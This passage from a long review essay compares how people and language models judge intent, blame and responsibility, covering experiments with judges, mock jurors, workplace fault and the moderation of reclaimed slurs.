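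A later experiment used four new cases in which both versions involved clear harm. In one, patients in a drug test lost either 10% of their hearing or all of it. Neither the 194 law students nor the 200 lay people who took part rated the worse harm as significantly more intentional.

But the law students saw little difference in severity between the versions. They rated the harm at 5.44 out of 7 in the milder versions and 5.75 in the worse ones, so the study was a weak test of a severity effect. The explanation also fails for the lay people who read the beach town story. Their ratings rose by 1.5 points, and excluding the one person who saw no harm changed nothing. The reply therefore weakens the case against legal professionals but doesn't settle it, especially since it tested students rather than judges.

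German law recognises forms of intent in which a person foresees a harm without wanting it, so a German law student who calls the mayor's act intentional may be applying the law correctly. But the law does not allow whether an act is intentional to depend on how bad the harm was.

A person's character may matter more than the severity of the harm they cause. *Making sense of business failure* (Strohmaier, 2020) reports five experiments, conducted with Kneer, about a company director called Devin. His suitcase company is close to insolvency when he orders supplies without warning the suppliers that they may not be paid, and the company then fails. In the original version, Devin either helps to run animal shelters or uses his influence to block them, and either the suppliers absorb their losses easily or many of them go out of business.

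The table shows the average ratings from 306 people in the fourth experiment, which used several descriptions of Devin's character. The first three ratings are out of 7.

| Judgment | Good character | Bad character |
|---|---|---|
| He damaged the suppliers intentionally | 2.86 | 4.45 |
| He knew he would damage them | 2.92 | 4.13 |
| He knew there was a substantial risk | 5.21 | 5.91 |
| Likelihood that the company would fail | 61% | 70% |
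| Share of the losses he should pay | 66% | 78% |

More severe losses for the suppliers raised the rating of intent from 3.28 to 4.00 but had no clear effect on the other judgments. Strohmaier reports that character affected the judgments of legal professionals in the same way as those of lay people.

Whether Devin runs an animal shelter is irrelevant to whether he expected to pay his suppliers. But in the first three experiments, the bad Devin was also indifferent to the suppliers themselves. This could suggest that he took the risk to them less seriously, although it doesn't show that he wanted them to lose money. Some of the effect may therefore come from a reasonable inference about his attitude. Even so, legal training does not seem to have prevented the effect among the professionals.

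### An appeal in a war-crimes case

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a case that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments by Spamann and Klöhn. The case is based on the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, who supported Bosnian Serb forces as head of the Yugoslav army. A trial court has convicted the defendant of aiding and abetting war crimes. The appeal judge must decide whether it is enough that he substantially helped forces he knew were committing crimes, or whether he must have "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

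The experiment varied two details, which gives four versions:

- *Sympathy*: the defendant either expressed deep regret and later joined a reconciliation commission, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.
- *Precedent*: an earlier decision either said that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction, or said that it is necessary, which supports reversing it.

GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Posner and Saran report some of these rates directly, and the others follow from the differences they list.

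| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction 56% of the time and the unsympathetic defendant's 93% of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to GPT-4o's decisions or the students'. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, the legal term for a judge who follows the rules and disregards everything else. The judges behaved more like realists, whose decisions also reflect morality, policy or feelings about the parties.

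The evidence that GPT-4o disregarded sympathy is stronger than the evidence that it followed precedent. Precedent did influence it, but it still upheld 76% of the convictions when the precedent supported reversal. It followed precedent much more reliably when that meant upholding a conviction. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have learned that appeal courts usually uphold lower courts' decisions. Departing from the precedent was not necessarily a legal error, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding. GPT-4o's decisions were also less stable than those of a strict rule-follower. When the researchers repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 decisions changed.

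The judges' figures are also uncertain, because only about eight judges decided each version. They upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction twice as often when the precedent was in his favour as when it was against him, an odd result that could easily be chance.

The case is also a limited test of how judges or GPT-4o assess a state of mind, because the facts were agreed and the dispute was mainly about what the law requires. A judge might have treated the defendant's regret as evidence that he lacked a guilty mind, but neither the judges nor GPT-4o gave that reason.

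### Telling a model to act like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They first asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, so it failed to predict the effect of sympathy.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to consider sympathy because real judges often do. It mentioned the defendant's later work for reconciliation but usually dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt, and sympathy still made no significant difference. The instruction did remove the effect of precedent, and this change, rather than sympathy, brought GPT-4o's overall rates slightly closer to the judges'.

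Next, the researchers gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold the war-crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when the researchers told it to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When judging as a realist, it wrote about the realities of war and the need for accountability, but used them to justify the result the precedent already supported.

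Sympathy affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one instruction, which had it play a legal scholar assessing the trial court's decision. It then agreed with the sympathetic defendant's conviction *more* often than with the unsympathetic defendant's. Posner and Saran regard this as bringing the model closer to the judges, but the judges had favored the sympathetic defendant. Being harsher to a remorseful defendant does not make the model a better substitute for judges than ignoring remorse would.

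### Newer models

Posner and Saran repeated the appeal 14 times, using seven models at various randomness settings. In 12 of these tests, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1.

Gemini 3 Pro's rates were closer to the students' than to the judges', but it followed precedent much more strictly than either group. Its rates differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60. The newer models almost always upheld the conviction when precedent supported it, so gaps this large imply that Gemini 3 Pro also reversed almost every conviction when precedent supported reversal. The students reversed only about 40% of the time in those cases.

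Some newer models did respond to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the sympathetic defendant at both randomness settings, and GPT-4.1 was more lenient at one of the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to him at one setting and showed no effect at the other. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed details that affected these models, because it received only summaries of the longest documents. This explanation is doubtful, since the details about the defendant's character were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

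In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a much more ordinary case, a dispute about a car accident that 61 US federal judges had decided in an experiment by Klerman and Spamann. A passenger is badly injured while her friend is driving, and her pain and other non-financial losses come to $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

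Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann treated as the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

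GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state in every case, while the judges did so in 52% of cases, close to chance. Of the models tested, only older ones that do not reason before answering did worse than the judges, and only slightly. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, so the judges' response to sympathy in the war-crimes appeal may not be typical.

The 52% figure may understate how well the judges did. South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, and a judge who gave more weight to the place of the accident was not necessarily ignoring the law. The result is good evidence that current models can apply a stated legal test without being distracted by sympathy. But the case involves no question of intent or blame, so it doesn't test how well models decide what someone knew from ambiguous evidence.

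### Models as jurors

A juror's task is closer to that one, because jurors have to weigh conflicting evidence. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock trial for sexual assault that Fraser and colleagues had run with people in 2023. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) read an eight-page transcript, rated the probability of guilt and gave a verdict. The researchers varied the defendant's race, his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model gave 32 responses to each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 2,304 across the three models.

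On average, the models estimated a higher probability of guilt than people did (about 64% versus 59%), but they convicted in only 21% of cases, while people convicted in 49%.

The models' ratings varied much less than people's, so fewer of them were high enough to support a conviction. This explains only part of the difference. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, the verdicts imply that people convicted when they put the probability of guilt above about 59%, and models when they put it above about 74%. The law sets no figure for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the models' threshold seems closer to that standard. The 21% is an average of very different models. In the researchers' regressions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of convicting were one or two per cent of o1-preview's.

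The number of accusers had by far the largest influence. Having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds of conviction by 18, raising convictions from roughly 3% of verdicts to roughly 39%. People also convicted more often when there were several accusers. Whether this is an error depends on the rules of evidence. Several independent accusations can make each one more credible, but they can also act as evidence of past behaviour, which courts restrict.

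The result for race is clearer. The models' odds of convicting were 1.58 times as high for White defendants as for Black ones, a gap of about six percentage points. The human participants in the earlier study were also harsher to White defendants. Sun and colleagues found that the models rated the White defendant as a more typical sex offender and as less credible, and both ratings statistically explained part of the gap. The models answered these rating questions before giving a verdict, which could have influenced it, but a pilot without the questions found the same bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

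In other respects, the models differed from people. They convicted more often when the accuser had reported the assault after 5 years than after 35, whereas the delay had little effect on people. They were also slightly harsher to the dentist than to the landscaper, but when o1-preview saw both transcripts side by side, it always picked the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. A test that shows a model both versions can therefore reveal a different bias from the one that affects its decisions when it sees only one.

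### Agreeing about responsibility but not about what follows

A judgment about responsibility is often the first step towards a decision. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, examined both the judgment and the decision using cases about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour. Patient B drank heavily, smoked, used drugs or, in some versions, ate badly. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study.

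Models and people held B almost equally responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A, while most models chose between the patients at random. Models chose A in 9.4% of cases with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. They also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

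A few models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people's choices but gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of cases. Some models rated B as highly responsible but still chose at random. In the reasoning the researchers could read, these models usually acknowledged B's responsibility and then set it aside on grounds of fairness. The preference for a random choice remained when the researchers reworded that option or asked only about the allocation.

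Someone can consistently believe that a smoker is responsible for smoking and that hospitals should not use blame to decide who gets a kidney. A doctor who agrees with a model about responsibility may therefore wrongly assume that they will also agree about treatment. Similarly, a model's rating of a defendant's fault may be a poor guide to the sentence it would recommend.

The study also tested something closer to the law of negligence by varying whether B knew about the health risk, did not know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way of finding out. These differences hardly affected people's ratings. Models held B much less responsible when B had no access to the information, which fits the legal idea that nobody is negligent for missing a risk they could not have discovered. But they drew little distinction between cases where B knew the risk and cases where B could easily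 have learned about it, which in a criminal case could be the difference between recklessness and negligence.

### Whose judgment should a model match?

Researchers can judge a model by the text of the law, by what experts do or by what the community thinks. The same result can meet one of these standards and fail another.

| Result | Text of the law | Expert practice | Community judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
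| GPT-4 calls the chairman's harm intentional but not his help | Wrong if the law requires purpose, or if knowledge is enough | Same direction as French judges, but more extreme | Close to most people's usage |
| GPT-4o ignores sympathy in the war-crimes appeal | Right | Unlike the federal judges | Not tested |
| GPT-5 always applies the correct state's law | Right | Unlike the federal judges | Not tested |
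| Models convict White defendants more often | Wrong | Not tested | Same direction as mock jurors |
| Most models allocate a kidney at random | Depends on the allocation rules | Not tested | Unlike most participants |

The argument for using the text of the law as the standard is that legislatures define mental states so that defendants do not depend on a particular judge's feelings. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde note that most systems of criminal law require courts to assess the guilty mind separately from the guilty act. Under this standard, a judge, juror or model makes an error when the severity of the harm or irrelevant information about character affects their assessment of the defendant's mental state.

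Realists reply that the text is incomplete and that following it mechanically can produce absurd results. Posner and Saran take this view seriously and discuss a 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm that predicted whether defendants would flee could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight, but many also weighed the seriousness of the offence and public safety. A formalist would say that these judges undermined the statute, while a realist might say that they made an unpopular law workable.

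Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a student, and few people think students make better judges. This argument is weak because students can be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm. The comparison also no longer fits a model such as Gemini 3 Pro, which followed precedent much more consistently than the students did.

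Expert practice is a useful standard when the experts broadly agree and can explain why, but a poor one when they conceal what influenced them. None of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it apparently affected their decisions. A model that fully imitated these judges would let sympathy affect its decisions while writing opinions about precedent. Posner and Saran doubt that a democracy would accept such a judge.

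The case for relying on community judgment is strongest where the law already requires it, as when jurors decide what a reasonable person would have done. Malle and Nelson want to extend this approach by bringing legal definitions of mental states closer to ordinary ones. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde object that a significant minority of people use "intentionally" differently from the majority, so the verdict could depend on which jurors hear the case. If the law also adopted the severity effect, it would have to specify how much harm must occur for knowledge to count as intent.

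The right comparison therefore depends on the question before the court. If a statute defines purpose or knowledge, a model should apply that definition even when most judges or jurors would not. If the court must decide what care was reasonable, an accurate account of how people disagree is more useful. When the law gives a judge discretion over a sentence, neither the statute nor an opinion survey determines the sentence, and someone has to give the real reasons for the choice and take responsibility for it.

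## How do models assign fault at work?

An employer who dismisses somebody for misconduct has to give reasons. Many managers now use software to assess their staff, but much less is known about how often they ask a language model who was at fault.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 middle managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Across the six countries, 14% said their firm had tools to penalise poor work, and 23% said it had tools to reward good work. Some of these tools contain no AI, so the figures don't show how many firms use language models. Among managers who used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when the software led to a wrong decision.

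A much-quoted American poll suggests that AI has a larger role. About 60% of 1,342 managers said they relied on it for decisions about their staff, but that figure covers decisions such as raises as well as dismissals, so it is weak evidence about misconduct. Another question found that 20% often or always let AI decide without human input. Resume Builder, a résumé company, commissioned the poll, and the law firm Proskauer introduces the results with "If a recent survey is to be believed" in *Survey of Managers Highlights The Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025).

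### AI in disciplinary cases

Official guidance is at an early stage. When Acas consulted on its *draft Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures* (2026), it noted that people had raised questions about the growing use of AI in these procedures, and asked whether the code or its other guidance should address this use. The consultation closed in September 2026.

The rulings that mention a chatbot mostly concern its use for writing. CG Law's *Dismissed by ChatGPT* describes an Australian employer who used ChatGPT to draft redundancy letters. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, criticised him for failing to meet a standard of "basic decency". HRD's *Owner used ChatGPT to draft redundancy notice* reports that the Commission objected that he never spoke to the worker face to face. The freelance writer Mike Toten describes another Australian case, in which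 an employer used ChatGPT to write a text message telling a legal assistant who was on leave that he had abandoned his job. The Commission treated the message as a dismissal. The claim that he had abandoned his job was false, but nothing suggests that it came from the model rather than the employer.

According to a ruling quoted in an article on the legal site Mondaq, a worker may have used ChatGPT to answer her employer's reasons for dismissing her. She argued that the employer had refused to adjust her job, but the dispute was about whether she could return to work at all.

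### Two sets of disputed timesheets

Two English tribunal cases show what a model would have to work out to assign fault. In *Stuart Lambert v Roof Maker Ltd* (2026), a company compared an engineer's timesheets with vehicle trackers and security cameras, found about ten hours that he had claimed but apparently not worked, and dismissed him for fraud. He explained that engineers who worked through lunch recorded a later finishing time to make up for it. His line manager confirmed this, but the director had not asked her before dismissing him. The judge ruled the dismissal unfair and found that the engineers "were doing what they believed was acceptable".

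The employer in *Benjamin Wright v Extraction Solutions Ltd* (2026) also accused a worker of claiming hours he had not worked. In this case, the timekeeping system showed that he had clocked on and then changed the entry to a much earlier time, and his explanations were not always consistent. The tribunal rejected his claim of unfair dismissal. (Wright had used AI to help write his second witness statement, and the judge noticed the change of style.)

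In both cases, the basic evidence was a gap between hours claimed and hours worked. A log of altered entries is much better evidence of dishonesty than the gap alone, and a line manager's approval of the practice is good evidence against dishonesty. Nobody had yet asked Lambert's line manager, so a model given only his timesheets, tracker data and camera footage would have lacked the most important fact and could have called him a fraud even if it reasoned perfectly about the file.

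British tribunals ask whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief and investigated reasonably. Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, argue that a manager who lets a model assess guilt may fail the first part of this test, because a model cannot form a belief. This argument seems weak, since the belief that counts is the manager's, and a manager can genuinely believe something after reading someone else's report. Their argument about the second part is stronger. If a model's summary leaves out context or misstates the evidence, the manager's belief may be genuine but rest on poor grounds, as the director's did in Lambert's case. The law firm Howard Kennedy adds that the worker has no say in how the manager words the prompt, although a different prompt could produce a very different answer.

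No study of models at work directly tests misconduct decisions, for example by giving a model a disciplinary file and asking whether the worker was dishonest, careless or mistaken. The closest studies test how models divide blame within a team, how they explain success and failure, and whether they agree with general claims about workers.

### Two people and a box

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in versions from 2024, to judge a fictional game show. Two contestants try to lift a box together, and the prompt describes each of them with three numbers:

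- *strength*: the greatest force they can exert, from 1 to 10;
- *effort*: the share of their strength that they use;
- *force*: strength multiplied by effort.

Suppose Ann and Tom try to lift a box that weighs 8. They succeed if their combined force at least equals its weight. Ann has a strength of 10 but makes only 30% effort, while Tom has a strength of 4 and makes 75% effort. Each exerts a force of 3, so their combined force is 6 and they fail.

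If blame depends on how much force each person contributed, Ann and Tom deserve equal blame. In a counterfactual judgment, blame depends on what would have happened if one of them had tried harder. With Tom's force unchanged, Ann needed a force of 5, or 50% effort, to lift the box. She could have chosen any of 70 higher effort levels, from 31% to 100%, and 51 of them would have lifted it, so her chance of changing the result was 51/70, or about 0.73. Tom's chance was zero, because even his full strength would have brought the total to only 7.

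The rule that best matched people's blame in earlier research combines these chances with actual effort:

$$\text{Blame}_A = \frac{1}{2}\left[(1 - E_A) + \frac{P_A + (1 - P_B)}{2}\right]$$

$E_A$ is the effort of the person being judged, $P_A$ is their chance of changing the result, and $P_B$ is their partner's chance. A person deserves less blame if their partner could easily have saved the lift. The table applies three rules to Ann and Tom, on a scale from 0 to 10.

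| Basis for blame | Ann (strong, idle) | Tom (weak, diligent) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual force | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Actual effort | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Actual effort and chance of changing the result | 7.8 | 1.9 |

The study used 55 combinations of numbers, each giving the two contestants the same strength, effort or force. When their force was the same, as with Ann and Tom, the models gave them similar blame for failure and similar credit for success. People gave more blame to the strong contestant who made little effort and more credit to the weak one who tried hard. When both contestants made the same effort, people treated them about equally, but the models gave more credit to the stronger one and more blame to the weaker one.

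Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models judged mainly by force. The next table shows how closely the models' ratings correlated with the force rule and with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Blame: force rule | Blame: people | Credit: force rule | Credit: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.11 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
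| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The evidence on how GPT-4o and GPT-4 assign blame is good. The evidence on credit is weaker, since all three models' credit ratings correlated more closely with people's ratings than with the force rule. GPT-4o-mini's blame ratings also did not match the force rule well. When two equally strong contestants failed, that model blamed them equally even if one had done far less.

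The team's follow-up, *Actual or counterfactual?*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and again found that models differ from people mainly when judging failure. The force rule was the best fit for seven of the ten models. Larger models' blame judgments were closer to people's, but the force rule usually remained the better explanation.

None of these models is current, and each had to give a number without writing out any reasoning. A newer model that reasons before answering could easily work out that Ann might have saved the lift and Tom could not, but it might not treat that difference as relevant to blame.

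### Blaming the idle and the diligent

A manager who asked GPT-4o about the failed lift might therefore hear that Ann and Tom were equally to blame. But Ann needs a reason to try harder, while Tom needs training, a stronger partner or a lighter box. In Malle and colleagues' theory of blame, an observer considers whether the person could have prevented the harm. Tom could not have, so a formal warning would punish him for being weak.

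The models' approach is easier to defend for rewards. In a second experiment, Xiang and colleagues asked how large a surprise bonus each contestant should get. The models' bonuses followed force (correlations of 0.71 to 0.95), while people's followed effort (0.97 and 0.98). Many firms pay salespeople a commission on what they sell, not on how hard they tried, and an employer can reasonably choose either policy. But a manager who wants to reward effort may not notice that the model is rewarding output. Xiang and colleagues suggest telling models that effort matters, but did not test whether this works.

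The problem may be worse in real cases. The game states everyone's strength and effort, but a personnel file is more likely to contain sales figures and missed deadlines. A model judging effort would have to infer it, and output is the easiest substitute. This could be especially unfair to disabled workers, for whom British employers must make reasonable adjustments, a duty restated in Acas' draft code.

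### Effort, ability, difficulty or luck

Without information about effort, a model may fall back on assumptions about the kind of person involved. *Talent or Luck?* tests this with short descriptions of people succeeding or failing in ten settings, including the workplace. Names and labels indicate each person's gender, race, religion or nationality. Three open models, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, choose between four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The study scores their answers by subtracting the probability of the external explanations from that of the internal ones:

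$$\text{score} = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

A positive score is favourable after a success, because the person gets the credit, and unfavourable after a failure.

Aya, the smallest model, mostly attributed both successes and failures to difficulty and luck, while Qwen and Llama most often chose effort. If an employee's project failed, one model could therefore attribute it to bad luck and another to a lack of effort.

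Group identity also changed the explanations, with the largest differences between men and women. The detailed results are more mixed than the study's conclusion that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, while the models mostly used external explanations for both White and Black men. The models often gave internal explanations for the failures of French, German, Japanese and Korean people. The clearest case of a group losing credit came from Qwen, which tended to attribute East Asian people's successes to external causes when the prompt also described a second successful person.

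Adding a second person who had also failed made all three models more likely to blame failure on the person's own effort or ability. This could matter in appraisals, where managers often compare colleagues. In other prompts, an observer offered an explanation, and the observer's identity influenced the model's own choice. This influence was among the strongest in the workplace setting. A complaint at work usually includes the writer's explanation, so a model might give the same explanation more weight from one colleague than from another.

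The prompts contain no evidence of how hard anyone worked, so no explanation is correct, and the study can't show whether these differences would persist if a file contained good evidence. Its score also doesn't separate low effort from low ability, a distinction that matters to employers. If a model puts the probability of low effort at 60%, low ability at 10%, difficulty at 20% and bad luck at 10%, the score is 0.4. Swapping the figures for effort and ability leaves the score unchanged, even though the most likely explanation changes from laziness to an inability to do the job.

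### Opinions about workers in general

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only on general propositions. It measured how far ten models agreed with a statement and with its mirror image, such as "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers" and the same sentence with the sexes reversed. Scores run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The study covered six topics in 12 languages and collected 43,200 responses.

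All ten models' answers leaned towards the view that candidates with a gap in their employment history perform as well as others, with average scores from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. Guey and colleagues know of no published study that establishes whether this is true.

The models were more reluctant to call men better managers than to call women better, but most did not say that women were better. Guey and colleagues' report that every model favoured female managers is therefore misleading. GPT-5.2 averaged −2.00 on the claim that men are more effective and −0.98 on the claim that women are, so it disagreed with both, but less strongly with the second. Eight other models did the same. Guey and colleagues describe the answers to the second claim as partial agreement, apparently because their scoring reverses the sign of those answers, which turns −0.98 into +0.98.

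Stated preferences on these six topics also may not predict how a model decides misconduct cases, since none of the topics concerns misconduct. A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it directly but still apply it to a person, as Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect in GPT-4. GPT-5 mini's verdicts on everyday conflicts changed with the gender of the people involved. To find out whether a model treats workers equally, an employer would need to give it the same disputed timesheets under a man's name and a woman's, and compare its findings about dishonesty.

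## Can models tell hostile intent from harmless use in content moderation?

Many platform rules depend on what a user was trying to do, but a content moderator usually has only a few words, perhaps an image and some account details, and seldom gets to question the user. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024) collect several examples of such rules in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*. Twitter, now X, defined hateful groups as those that had "systematically and intentionally" supported hateful conduct. Instagram told users to express their intent clearly when sharing hate speech to challenge it.

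Intent is a state of mind, so a moderator has to infer it from the words and their context. ToxicBert, an older program for detecting abuse, classifies "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. Most people would take it as a joke because they know how flatmates talk.

### Whose purpose counts?

Suppose a man films himself ranting about refugees. A journalist posts the clip to expose him, and one of her followers shares it because he agrees with the rant. The footage is the same each time, but the man and the follower want to spread contempt, while the journalist wants to condemn the rant. Wang and colleagues argue that moderators must therefore identify which person and which act they are judging. The person could be the creator, the poster, a sharer or someone who promotes the post. If the platform is reviewing the follower's post, his purpose matters most,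 and a short caption may be the only evidence of it.

The person who appears to be speaking in a video may not be responsible for it. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* concerns a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it on Facebook. A moderator could not infer the creator's or poster's intent from the politician's real opinions.

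Platforms also rarely specify what kind of intent they mean. Someone who posts a cruel joke to amuse his friends may know it will hurt other readers without wanting to hurt them. Wang and colleagues count this as intent if he is aware the harm is likely and is indifferent to it. That standard is looser than knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*, which requires practical certainty, and closer to recklessness.

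Datasets for training and testing abuse detectors often leave out intent. Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 English-language datasets published between 2016 and 2024. Only 20 mentioned intent in the instructions to annotators, the people who label the posts, and only 15 gave annotators context, such as the rest of the conversation. Three datasets did both and also had annotators identify the target, so a detector trained on the other 39 learns mostly what hostile posts look like.

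### Five uses of one slur

The five posts in the table all contain the same slur for gay men. The last column applies Meta's exceptions for clearly condemning or reporting a slur, or using it about oneself.

| Post | Use | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger replies to a gay man's holiday photo with the slur | Attack | Remove |
| A gay man writes that somebody shouted the slur at him on a bus | Quotation | Keep |
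| A gay man captions a photo of himself and his friends with the slur and a heart | Reclaimed use | Keep |
| A comedian plays a pompous bigot who uses the slur and makes a fool of himself | Satire | Keep if readers can tell who the joke is on |
| A user repeats the slur from someone else's comment and tells them to stop using it | Counter-speech | Keep |

A slur is "reclaimed" when members of the group it targets use it to express pride or affection. The stranger's reply and the friend's caption could consist of the same word and emoji, since an attacker can add a heart sarcastically. To tell them apart, a moderator would need to know how the people are related, which the text may not show. Knowing that the writer is gay would help but would not be enough, because gay people can also use the slur to insult each other.

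Satire is the least certain of the five. People who post attacks often say afterwards that they were joking, and an audience can enjoy a bigoted character's lines without noticing that he is the target. Twitch, a live-streaming site, lists exceptions to its ban on hateful slurs for empowering use, endearment and song lyrics, but doesn't mention satire.

### Should platforms judge effects instead?

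Moderators could avoid these problems by judging posts only by their effect on readers. A slur can frighten or humiliate someone whatever its author meant. Moderators cannot verify what an author was thinking, so a rule based on intent favours people who are good at inventing excuses. Such a rule also protects more harmful posts because, as Wang and colleagues note, it adds a condition that platforms must meet before removing anything. TikTok's definition of hate speech avoids requiring intent by covering content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group.

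However, the effect of a post depends partly on what readers think its author meant. The friends in the photo are unlikely to feel attacked by the caption. Removing the account of the incident on the bus would silence the victim and protect hardly anyone. A moderator who judges effects also has to decide which readers count and guess how they will react, which may be no easier than guessing the author's purpose. Twitch's rules show how hard it is to leave intent out. They forbid hateful slurs "regardless of your intent" and then allow empowering uses "when such intent is clear".

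A platform can use different tests for different decisions. When it hides a post to protect readers, it can reasonably give more weight to the post's effects. Suspending the author's account is a penalty, so the platform should consider more carefully what the author meant, as the English courts did once they began to punish. Purpose still matters when the platform only hides a post, because that also harms an innocent author.

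### How far do people agree?

A fair test of a model needs a reliable human answer to compare it with, which may not exist for reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) selected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the f-word (for gay men), the n-word (for Black people) and the b-word (for women). They recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black, LGBTQ and female AI researchers, and each annotator judged a slur that their own community had reclaimed.

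The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Across all the questions, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and only 0.06 for the n-word. Making an assumption about the author's identity hardly improved agreement. When annotators decided whether they would report a post as hate speech, alpha was 0.18 if they assumed the author belonged to the community and 0.15 if they assumed the author did not.

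Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that personal history explained some of the disagreement. Someone who has had a slur shouted at them may hear it differently from someone who knows it mainly as a joke between friends. The annotators received no training. Professional moderators who apply a detailed rulebook would probably agree with each other more often, but their decisions would not necessarily be closer to what the writers meant.

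### Testing models on reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on the same 300 posts. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B. The other four were moderation tools: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. None of the eight is a leading model as of late 2026. Perspective API, an older Google service that scores text for toxicity, provided a baseline.

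The task was to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. For the correct answer, Chance and Chang took the majority view of at least five annotators from the relevant community. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which the model and the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. A model that labeled a random 59% of posts as reclaimed would agree with the annotators about 52% of the time, and its kappa would be 0.

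Across the three slurs, kappa between the models and the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. At a kappa of 0.30, a model that called 59% of posts reclaimed would agree with the annotators on only about 66% of all posts. Models did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was below zero and the highest was 0.04. The specialised tools were not consistently better or worse than the general models.

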